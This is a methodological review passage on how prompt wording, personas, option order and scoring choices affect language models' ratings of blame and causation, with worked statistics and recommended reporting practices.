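Liu and colleagues also paired personas that disagreed about a dispute and had them argue for up to five rounds, giving a new rating each time. The typical probability the model assigned to its chosen rating rose from about 76% to 99%, whether or not the rating had changed. This rise is weak evidence that the model's judgment became firmer, because by then the conversation contained its own earlier ratings and arguments.

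Mood instructions resemble personas but describe a temporary state. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) measured how strongly models agreed that someone in a legal case was to blame. Anger makes people blame more, but prompts meant to induce anger had weak or inconsistent effects on the Olmo 3 models.

### Differences between personas and within one

If a model gives a different rating each time it plays the same persona, some of the apparent difference between two personas may be noise. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, measured variation within a persona separately from variation between personas. They used the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, whose 30 questions cover harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In one question, the model rates from 0 to 5 how relevant someone's emotional suffering is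 to deciding whether something is right or wrong.

The questionnaire measures general moral concerns, not judgments about specific cases. A persona who cares a lot about authority might blame Billy more for ignoring the rule, but the questionnaire doesn't test that.

Fifteen models, most of them from 2025, answered as 100 personas. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), a follow-up that uses the same measures, gives an example: "a senior tour guide specialized in Himalayan flora". Each model answered each question ten times as each persona, at a temperature of 0.1. For every combination of persona and question, let μ be the average of the ten ratings and σ their standard deviation. Then

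robustness R = 1 / (average of σ over all personas and questions)

susceptibility S = average over questions of (standard deviation of μ across personas).

Suppose a model answers one question as two personas, a tour guide who always answers 4 and a soldier who answers 1 half the time and 3 the other half. σ is 0 for the tour guide and 1 for the soldier, which average 0.5, so R is 2. μ is 4 for the tour guide and 2 for the soldier, which have a standard deviation of 1, so S is 1.

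The table ranks the models by robustness. The middle column is 1/R, the typical variation within one persona in points on the scale.

| Model | Robustness R | Variation within a persona | Susceptibility S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 107.7 | 0.01 | 0.75 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92.0 | 0.01 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.7 | 0.04 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.5 | 0.07 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 12.9 | 0.08 | 0.66 |
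| GPT-4.1 Nano | 12.3 | 0.08 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 11.3 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.0 | 0.10 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 9.8 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.6 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4.4 | 0.23 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 4.1 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 3.3 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| Grok 4 | 3.3 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.3 | 0.31 | 0.70 |

Robustness is the reciprocal of the variation in a model's ratings, so small differences in variation can look large. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is about 33 times as robust as DeepSeek V3, but DeepSeek's ratings typically varied by only 0.31 of a point and Claude's by 0.01. In every model, ratings differed between personas by more than twice as much as they varied within a persona, so noise can't explain the differences between personas. All these models would be less robust at the higher temperatures that many studies use.

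Robustness and susceptibility are almost unrelated across models (a correlation of −0.03). Models from the same developer tend to be similarly robust, while susceptibility shows no clear grouping. Costa and colleagues infer that robustness comes mainly from the later training that turns a model into an assistant, and susceptibility from the initial training on text. The evidence is indirect, because models from one developer often share their initial training too, and the study did not compare any model before and after the later stage. With only 15 models from six developers, the study could also easily have missed a real grouping in susceptibility.

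### Two hundred personas with the same lean

*Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and Cho, 2024), an earlier study, seems to point the other way. The researchers gave seven models the same moral questionnaire and another about personal values. The models answered as 200 random people, described by sex, age, income, religion, occupation, country and other details. On average, about 60% of answers fell on the same one of the six options. The researchers call this persistent lean "inertia".

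Their inertia index is one minus the normalised entropy of the answers across all personas, so a higher value means the answers are more alike. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used the same entropy measure for repeated verdicts. The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far personas moved the answers from those given without a persona. It is 0 when the two sets of answers have the same distribution.

| Moral concern | Inertia index | Divergence from no persona | Answers in the top two options |
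|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 0.50 | 0.29 | 91% |
| Harm | 0.46 | 0.29 | 89% |
| Loyalty | 0.20 | 0.47 | 68% |
| Authority | 0.19 | 0.48 | 66% |
| Purity | 0.17 | 0.43 | 62% |

The same set of answers can show both inertia and susceptibility. Suppose that 100 personas each give a settled answer to one question: 10 answer 3, 60 answer 4 and 30 answer 5. The standard deviation, and therefore S, is 0.6. The inertia index is 0.50, and 90% of the answers fall on two neighbouring options. Lee and colleagues would call this strong inertia, while Costa and colleagues would report a susceptibility only slightly below the lowest in their table.

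The real results are close to this example. Across the 15 models that Costa and colleagues tested, susceptibility averaged 0.63 for harm, 0.55 for fairness, and about 0.91 for loyalty, authority and purity. Both studies therefore suggest that personas change how strongly models endorse avoiding harm and being fair but rarely make them reject either, and that personas have more effect on the other three concerns. The studies used different personas and mostly different models, so the close match in the numbers is partly luck, but the shared pattern is good evidence that the two studies don't conflict.

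Some of the other evidence for inertia is weaker. Lee and colleagues drew three separate sets of 200 personas and found that the average answers correlated above 0.99 between sets. Two random samples of 200 people would also give similar averages, however much the people within each sample disagreed. The lean also weakened when the researchers put the items in random order, with the score for harm falling from 0.60 to 0.14 points above the average concern.

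The personas did affect the models' ratings. In the three models with suitable data, the average rating for tradition was 2.48 for non-religious personas and 4.32 for Orthodox ones. The persona's sex made almost no difference to the rating of any value.

On blame questions, shifts of this size would, like those from answer formats, mostly change the verdict on close calls.

### When a persona has a stake

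Experiments on whom to save show larger effects, though they measure choices, not blame. The Moral Machine experiment gave people the kind of self-driving car dilemmas that Takemoto later gave to models. In *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025) gave 10,000 such scenarios to three older models under seven pairs of opposed personas, such as old and young or religious and non-religious. For each persona, they calculated a preference between −1 and 1 on each of nine attributes. They measured the distance between two personas as the square root of the sum of the nine squared differences.

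For GPT-4o, the conservative and progressive personas were the furthest apart, at 0.48. The progressive persona reversed GPT-4o's usual preference for sparing people of higher social status. But Kim and colleagues generated the scenarios with Takemoto's method, in which Oh and Demberg found that some kinds of people appeared mostly as "Case 1". A persona that changed GPT-4o's preference for a label could therefore seem to have changed its values. The results for Llama 2 are even less reliable, because it gave a clear choice in 93% of scenarios without a persona but in only 7% as a conservative and 6% as a religious person.

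The persona's demographic details had little effect on ratings in a story where the persona had nothing to gain. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, had five models rate the motives and moral character of a doctor who either reported fraudulent billing or kept quiet. An age difference of nearly 16 years between personas changed ratings by at most 0.22 points on a six-point scale, and usually by less than 0.10. Student status had a similarly small effect.

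A short demographic label had far more effect in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* by Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026). The models, which included GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, chose which of two groups to save from death. The groups differed in size and in one characteristic, such as sex, age or wealth. Telling the model that it belonged to one of the groups changed how often it saved that group by an average of 19 percentage points. Rerunning the prompts without that label changed the rates by only 1.1 points.

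The results probably differ because the persona has a stake in only one of the tasks. "You are a woman" is background information when the model judges a doctor's motives, but it gives the persona a stake when the model chooses between saving women and saving men. Another test by Blandfort and colleagues fits this explanation. When models had to guess, without evidence, whether an old or a young person in a story had been forgetful, telling them they were old or young had a significant effect in only 25% of conditions, compared with 80% when lives were at stake. The tasks differ in other ways too, so a direct test would keep the story fixed and vary only whether the persona stands to gain.

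Such labels had much less effect on whom models chose to save when the models used reasoning. Blandfort and colleagues suggest that reasoning leads models to discount the labels on principle.

### Obedience or instability

A persona instruction is meant to change the model's answers. If a model blames the same person more when told to answer as a strict headteacher than as an easygoing uncle, it has followed the instruction, and it would be wrong to count the difference as instability.

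This objection is right when a model shifts its answers in the direction the persona implies and gives much the same answers when asked again. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026), telling two models to prioritise a particular value made it their top value in all 20 combinations of model and value, even when they normally ranked it low. The Claude models in the role-play study also seem to follow their personas. They varied about as much between personas as most other models did, but gave almost identical ratings each time they played the same one. A high susceptibility score is therefore not necessarily a fault.

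Liu and colleagues report that GPT-4o blamed the author more under every group of personas than it did with no persona. The groups included opposites, such as libertarian-left and authoritarian-right personas, and agreeable and disagreeable ones. Obedience to the persona explains less here, because no trait can account for a shift that all the groups share. The shift must come from something the persona prompts have in common, such as their length or the instruction to answer as someone else.

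One-sided effects are also hard to explain as obedience. In the experiment by Blandfort and colleagues, Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning saved men and women about equally often. Telling it that it was male changed nothing, but telling it that it was female made it save women 99% of the time. A model playing someone who favours their own group should have changed its choices under both personas, and a model playing someone impartial should not have changed them under either.

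Contradictions within one persona also count as instability. *Incoherent by Design?* found such contradictions between answers given under the same ethical theory. Following the theory can't explain them, but the cases differed slightly, so some of the contradictions may be reasonable.

A researcher could separate the two explanations by adding a persona with no relevant content, such as "You are a person", and by rewording the real persona. If the empty persona changes the rating as much as the real one, the content isn't responsible. Even a bland persona can affect how a model responds. In *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026), one model passed the questionnaire's attention check on both the forward and reversed scales only after the prompt described it as a neutral Nordic respondent. The researchers left out another version of that persona because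 it named the moral concerns the questionnaire measures, and the answers might have just repeated them.

The objection fails when the experimenter chose the persona incidentally and the result appears as the model's own judgment. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva told models that they were a tool for evaluating moral dilemmas. The whistleblower prompts, as printed in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026), begin by telling the model that it is taking part in a psychology survey. Liu and colleagues' question casts the model as an impartial observer. These are all sensible setups, but a tool, a survey participant and an observer might rate Billy differently. If a study reports only that "GPT-4o blames Billy", readers can't know that the model gave the rating in one of these roles. No study discussed here asks the same blame question while varying only the sentence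 that assigns the role.

A persona instruction also gives the model less reason to change its answers to causation questions. Whether the horse would have held without Billy doesn't depend on the age or politics of the person answering, so a persona with the same information should give the same answer. In MoCa, 25 personas changed the model's agreement with people less on causation than on permissibility. But a persona might reasonably affect whether the model calls Billy *the* cause. If the everyday idea of causing includes responsibility, someone who cares more about rules has a reason to single him out.

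## How much agreement depends on the prompt, and how to report it

Suppose a study using one prompt reports that a model's blame ratings correlate 0.75 with people's. A slightly different wording might have given 0.60 or 0.85. Exam boards have the same problem when one examiner marks an essay that another would have marked more harshly. Psychologists developed generalizability theory to work out how much of the variation in marks comes from the essays and how much from the marking. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) applies the theory to language models that grade written English, and the same method works for blame and causation ratings.

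### Splitting a rating into parts

If a model rates every story under several prompts and answers each prompt more than once, any single rating is a sum:

rating = overall average + story + prompt + story-by-prompt + leftover.

The story part is how much more blame the model assigns in this story than in others, whatever the prompt. The prompt part is how far a prompt raises or lowers all the ratings together. The story-by-prompt part is how a prompt changes the ratings of one story in particular, for example if the word "fault" raises Billy's blame ratings only when he knew the rule. The remainder is the variation between identical runs.

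Call the variances of these four parts Vs, Vp, Vsp and Ve. For ratings averaged over n prompts with r repeats of each, the generalizability coefficient is

G = Vs / (Vs + Vsp/n + Ve/(n r)).

G is roughly the expected correlation between the averages from one set of n prompts and those from a new set of n prompts. It omits Vp because a prompt that raises every rating equally doesn't change how the stories compare. When the level of the ratings also matters, Vp/n is added to the denominator, and Kishore calls the result dependability.

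Both coefficients can be calculated from these invented variances on a seven-point blame scale: Vs = 1.0, Vp = 0.2, Vsp = 0.3 and Ve = 0.1.

| Prompts × repeats | Answers per story | G | Dependability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| 1 × 10 | 10 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| 2 × 5 | 10 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| 5 × 2 | 10 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 10 × 1 | 10 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

Asking the same question ten times hardly helps, because repeats reduce only the leftover variance. Repeats can also give false reassurance. Two runs of one prompt would correlate at (1.0 + 0.3)/1.4 = 0.93, because the prompt affects each story's rating the same way in both runs. Two different prompts would correlate at only 1.0/1.4 = 0.71.

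Kishore's example, which uses simulated ratings, has the same gap. Reliability is about 0.93 between runs but 0.74 when prompts and models both count as sources of error. Much of that drop comes from disagreement between models, which isn't error for someone studying a single model. With the model held fixed, Kishore's variances give a G of 0.84.

Ten prompts asked once each give the best average, but the researcher can't tell what moved the ratings. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that a design with one run per prompt can't separate the interaction from the leftover, so it can't measure its noise floor. The paper uses three runs, and gives the smallest difference that a design can reliably detect between two systems as about 1.96√(2σ²), where σ² is the error variance. The same formula applies to two stories, with σ² = Vsp/n + Ve/(n r). The smallest detectable difference between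 two stories on the seven-point scale is then about 1.75 points with one prompt asked once, and 0.73 with five prompts asked twice each.

Adding stories doesn't remove the prompt's effect on the average rating. With the invented variances and one prompt, the standard error of the model's average blame rating is 0.46 points for 100 stories and still 0.45 for 10,000. Ten prompts and 100 stories bring it down to 0.17. Confidence intervals that ignore the prompt's effect can be too narrow. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had models judge which of two chatbot answers was better and calculated ordinary 95% confidence intervals from one judge and one prompt. With 2,000 comparisons, the intervals contained the right value only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around the result for that particular judge and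 prompt.

Huang reports real G values of 0.79 to 0.97 for a single form of the acceptability ratings, so one prompt would put those moral dilemmas in roughly the right order. But the dilemmas ranged from clearly acceptable to clearly unacceptable, which makes Vs large. In the invented example, lowering Vs to 0.25 and leaving the other variances unchanged reduces a single prompt's G from 0.71 to 0.38. A set of close calls, where Vs is small, therefore needs more prompts to reach the same G.

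A high G also doesn't mean that the ratings are right or resemble people's. Kishore built a bias towards long answers into the simulated model scores. The averaged scores still correlated 0.88 with human scores, and none of the reliability figures revealed the bias. Similarly, if a model blamed whichever child the story described at greater length, it might make that error under every prompt, and G would go up.

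### Shifts and reorderings

Prompt effects and story-by-prompt effects distort an agreement score in different ways. In this invented example, people and a model rate Billy's blame from 0 to 100, and a rating above 50 counts as "yes".

| | People | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billy may ride too | 20 | 20 | 35 | 45 |
| Has not heard the rule | 40 | 40 | 55 | 60 |
| Knows the rule | 60 | 60 | 75 | 40 |
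| Knows it and has been sent away once | 80 | 80 | 95 | 55 |
| Correlation with people | | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Yes/no match | | 100% | 75% | 50% |

Prompt B adds 15 points to every rating. The correlation stays perfect, but the match falls because one story crosses the cut-off. Prompt C lowers both scores because it changes which stories get the most blame. Its average is the same as prompt A's, so a researcher who compared only the averages would wrongly conclude that the wording made no difference.

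Near the ends of a scale, a uniform shift is harder to distinguish from a story-by-prompt effect. If prompt B had added 40 points, the last rating would have stopped at 100 while the first rose by the full 40, so part of the shift would have become a story-by-prompt effect. With yes/no answers, a uniform shift flips only the close calls, so the calculated variances will also attribute some uniform shifts to particular stories. Kishore recommends checking results from short scales with a statistical model for ordered categories.

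### The best of 25 prompts

Researchers who try many prompts and report the best one will usually overstate agreement, even if all the prompts are equally good. Suppose each prompt's true rate of agreement with people is 29% and the test has 62 dilemmas. The standard error of each measured rate is √(0.29 × 0.71/62), or about 5.8 percentage points. Some prompts will score above 29% by chance and others below, and the researcher will report the highest score.

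Messing gives the expected inflation from picking the best of K prompts as the standard error times the average maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution. For 25 draws that average is about 1.97, so the best of 25 equally good, independent prompts should score about 11 points above their mean.

The persona experiment by Nie and colleagues has almost exactly these numbers. On permissibility, the 25 personas averaged 28.9% and the best scored 37.1%, a lead of 8.2 points. Luck alone would produce a larger lead if the scores were independent, but they aren't, because every persona answered the same 62 dilemmas. Personas that answer alike all do well on an easy set and badly on a hard one, so luck separates them less. If ρ is the correlation between two personas' matches across dilemmas, the expected lead is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), which reduces it to 8.0 points when ρ is 0.5 and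 5.1 when ρ is 0.8. Nie and colleagues don't report this correlation, so the best persona's lead could be entirely luck or partly real.

Because the model's answers involved no random choice, the 18.6-point gap between the best and worst personas shows that the persona changed the answers on at least 11 dilemmas. The best persona still might not match people better than the worst on new dilemmas.

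Giving the personas the same dilemmas also affects the margin of error for the average persona, which Nie and colleagues report as 1.6 points. The usual formula gives that margin for about 3,100 independent answers, but there were only 62 dilemmas. If all the personas had answered alike, the margin for new dilemmas would be about 11 points. The true margin is somewhere between 1.6 and 11 points.

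A researcher who has the individual answers can calculate how large a lead to expect from luck. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (Marchenko and Somov, 2026) uses a paired bootstrap. For MoCa, this would mean drawing 62 dilemmas at random, with repeats allowed, and keeping all the personas' answers to each dilemma together. The researcher would then take each persona's lead over the baseline prompt in that draw, subtract its lead in the original data, and record the largest result. The average over thousands of draws is the lead the top persona would get from luck if no persona were really better than the baseline.

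Marchenko and Somov applied this to prompts for detecting toxic comments, scoring each prompt on the group of comments where the model did worst. The best of 36 prompts scored 1.9 points higher than the starting prompt, but chance alone would have produced a gain of 2.7. On a different task, spotting contradictions between sentences, the best gain was larger than chance would have produced, so searching for a better prompt can work. But the gains may not carry over to other models. Four prompts clearly helped Gemma 3 12B on its weakest group, but none helped either of two other models, and two made at least one of those models significantly worse.

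The standard remedy is to choose the prompt on some stories and score it on others. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that this is necessary even though the model learns nothing from the stories, because the bias comes from the researcher's choice of prompt. With few stories, a single split wastes data. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead split the items many times. For each split, they use one part to weight a fixed shortlist of prompts by their scores and the other to evaluate the weighted result. They then average over the splits. This estimates how well the whole procedure of choosing a prompt would do on new items, rather than identifying the prompt that scored best.

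When stories come in near-identical versions, as many in MoCa do, all versions of a scenario should stay on the same side of the split between stories used to choose the prompt and stories used to score it. Otherwise, the scoring stories aren't really new.

### Does strict scoring create the problem?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the sensitivity to prompt wording in published studies comes from the scoring rather than the models. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates and compared two scoring methods. For the strict method, they compared the probabilities of the listed options or extracted the answer with fixed rules. For the other, they gave a second model the question, the correct answer and the reply, and had it decide whether the two answers meant the same thing.

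On a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under strict scoring. The standard deviation was 28 points, compared with half a point when a model judged the answers. The ranking of four open models was also more stable with a model as the judge, as the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

Messing's results on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, support the argument. Four prompt variants produced accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%, and prompts accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the estimated score. A fifth variant left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many replies were cut off before they reached an answer. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the prompts' share of the variance to 70%.

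But a model's accuracy can stay stable across prompts while its answers to individual questions change. Hua and colleagues also had people check Gemma 2's replies to 50 of the science questions. For 86% of the questions, the replies were either right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12. That share was 73% over all six benchmarks and only 52% on a set of graduate-level science questions. Changes from wrong to right and from right to wrong nearly cancelled out in the average. In a study of blame, each such change would mean that the model judged the same person differently.

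The argument is also harder to apply to questions without a correct answer, because the model scoring the replies has no answer key. Misread replies also can't explain the biggest format effects in moral judgment, since most of the models that Huang tested wrote a readable "no" and the models in the Reddit study filled in a labelled verdict. The argument is strongest when the scoring discards a lot of the model's output, as when Nie and colleagues rescaled the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" and dropped everything else. Anyone who finds a large prompt effect should read a sample of the raw replies under each prompt before calling it a change of judgment.

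### How well could a model agree with people?

People disagree with one another, so even a perfect model of human judgment wouldn't reach a correlation of 1. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) uses two ceilings. The first is the correlation between a typical rater and the average of the others. The second is based on the reliability of the average rating and applies to an ideal model with none of an individual's quirks. A model that reaches the first ceiling agrees with the group about as well as one person does, but it can still be well short of the second.

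These ceilings are usually too high for comparing prompts, because everyone in the human study read the same wording. Two groups of people can agree partly because the wording affected both in the same way, as can two runs of one prompt. In an invented example, suppose the variance in a group's average ratings is 1.0 from differences between stories, 0.2 from wording affecting ratings differently across stories, and 0.1 from noise. The average ratings of two groups would correlate at 1.2/1.3 = 0.92 if they read the same wording, but at 1.0/1.3 = 0.77 if they read different wordings.

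*Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), a study of whether images look authentic, calculates the ceiling on agreement between people and a model as √(r_human × r_model), where each r is a reliability. With a reliability of 0.77 for people and a G of 0.71 for a model that answers one different prompt, the ceiling is 0.74. A researcher who used only people's same-wording reliability would get a ceiling of √0.92 = 0.96. If the model's agreement with people were 0.74, it would then appear to judge quite differently from them, even though it ranked the stories exactly as they do once the effects of wording had averaged out.

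The direct solution is to give people the variants too. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compares how people and models respond to the same changes of context in moral scenarios. How closely a model agreed with people on the original scenarios was only partly related to how similarly its answers shifted. The answers of OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, a small open model, shifted much as people's did, even though it agreed little with them on the original scenarios. These changes of context could reasonably alter a judgment, but the same comparison would work for rewordings that keep the meaning the same.

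### Which wording should count

When prompts disagree, one option is to average them. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, asked 28 models to choose between two actions in 1,367 moral scenarios. They put each scenario into six question forms, made from three templates with the actions in both orders. The averaged preference for action a is

p(a) = Σ p(a | z) p(z),

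where p(a | z) is how often the model chooses a under form z, and p(z) is the weight of that form. They weighted all six equally, but acknowledge that the analyst has to choose the weights and that different weights can lead to different conclusions.

Suppose a model chooses to tell the truth 90% of the time under two of the templates and 10% under the third. Weighting the templates equally gives an average of 63%. An analyst who thinks half the users ask in the third way would get 50% and call the model undecided.

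A model that chooses to tell the truth 63% of the time under every form gets the same average, so the average alone can't distinguish the two models. Scherrer and colleagues therefore also measure consistency, which is one minus the average divergence of each form's answers from the overall average. With base-2 logarithms, the steady model scores 1 and the other scores 0.52. They separately measure uncertainty within each form, which is 0.95 for the steady model and 0.47 for the other, because the other usually gives the same answer when a form is repeated but changes it between forms.

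Other researchers keep the exact wording that people saw. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues (2026) gave 12 moral scenarios from earlier experiments to ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet, with the original questions, options and scales. They recognised that models can favour an option's position or label, but argued that a direct comparison requires the same prompt. This is a good argument because if a wording affects people and models alike, using it for both keeps that effect from looking like disagreement. Averaging the model's answers over five other wordings would make the effect look like disagreement.

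The same wording can still affect a model in ways it doesn't affect people. Some Claude models, for example, have a strong tendency to answer "no". Barabadi and colleagues reordered the options as a supplementary check, but their summary table compares older and newer model versions instead, so readers can't tell how much the order mattered. Their tables also count each model as one respondent who chose each answer 100% of the time, which hides any variation in its answers.

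Free text avoids printed options, but replies about blame are harder to sort than Huang's choices between two courses of action. Two people sorted replies for van Nuenen and Sachdeva, and their agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa) was 0.57 for the five verdicts and 0.76 for whether the narrator was at fault at all. Researchers could therefore use free text for coarse questions about blame, but not yet to measure fine differences in degree.

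These methods serve different purposes. The exact wording shown to human participants is best for comparing a model with people, so it should be the reference prompt. An average over variants better describes how the model tends to judge, and free-text answers are closer to what users see. Whichever method a researcher chooses, the spread across variants shows how much the choice mattered.

### What to report

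A study of blame or causation ratings should follow these rules.

1. Fix the variants before collecting any answers, and include the wording that people saw. Otherwise it is too easy to keep the variants that gave the expected result. Kishore suggests six to ten paraphrases, with two experts confirming that they are equivalent. A paraphrase that adds a criterion asks a different question, while near-copies make the model look steadier than it is.
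2. Use every order of the options, and report the orders separately as well as together. The average cancels a preference for a position but hides how strong it was. With letter labels, swap their meanings too, because balancing the order doesn't reveal a tendency to affirm.
3. Repeat each prompt at least three times, if only on some of the stories. Without repeats, there is no noise floor to compare the flip rate with. Mix the variants within a session so that a change in the model doesn't look like an effect of wording.
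4. Count refusals and unreadable answers for each variant. Himmelreich found that they accounted for most of GPT-4o's variation on the trolley problem. Barabadi and colleagues followed refusals with a request to choose one of the options. That is a different prompt, so answers obtained in this way belong in a separate row.
5. Give the average, the spread and the worst variant, next to the score for always giving the commonest answer. An average can look respectable even if one reasonable wording does worse than a constant answer.
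6. If the study selects a prompt, select it on other stories and say how many prompts were in the running. The expected inflation grows with that number.
7. Record the model version, the dates, the settings and any backend identifier. OpenAI's interface returns a code for the configuration that served each reply. Himmelreich didn't save it, and so couldn't check whether it had changed when GPT-4o's answers drifted over nine days.
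8. Describe the human data in the same detail. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, asks for the number of human participants and any differences between their test and the model's. For blame ratings, the differences should include wording, scale, option order and whether people saw one story or several.

The table shows example results from an invented study of one model. The study uses 60 stories and 12 prompt variants (six wordings, each with the options in both orders), with three repeats of each combination of story and variant. Ratings are on a six-point scale, and the model's rating counts as a match if it falls in the same half of the scale as people's average. The researchers tested one dated version of the model on 12 October and repeated the reference prompt on 26 October, by which time the backend identifier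 had changed.

| | Causation | Blame |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the wording people saw | 73% | 70% |
| Same prompt two weeks later | 72% | 67% |
| Average match over the 12 variants | 71% | 64% |
| Worst and best variant | 65% and 77% | 50% and 73% |
| Match after averaging the ratings over all variants | 75% | 68% |
| Always giving the commonest answer | 55% | 58% |
| New groups of people given the other variants | 88% | 82% |
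| Answers that change half when the same prompt is repeated | 11% | 11% |
| Answers that change half between variants | 22% | 28% |
| G for one prompt asked once | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| G for all variants and repeats | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Refused or unreadable, average and worst variant | 0.5% and 1% | 3% and 9% |
| Prompt chosen on 20 other stories: match there and here | 80% and 75% | 85% and 68% |

Every variant of the causation question beats a constant answer, but at least one variant of the blame question does worse than one. The first row alone doesn't show this difference, because there the model does about equally well on both questions. The prompt chosen using 20 blame stories matched people on 85% of those stories but only 68% of the rest. Averaging over variants brings G for blame to 0.97, so a different set of similar variants would rank the stories in nearly the same order. The choice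 of wording is therefore unlikely to explain the remaining gap between the model's 68% and the 82% that new groups of people reach, though the gap is only eight stories out of 60.
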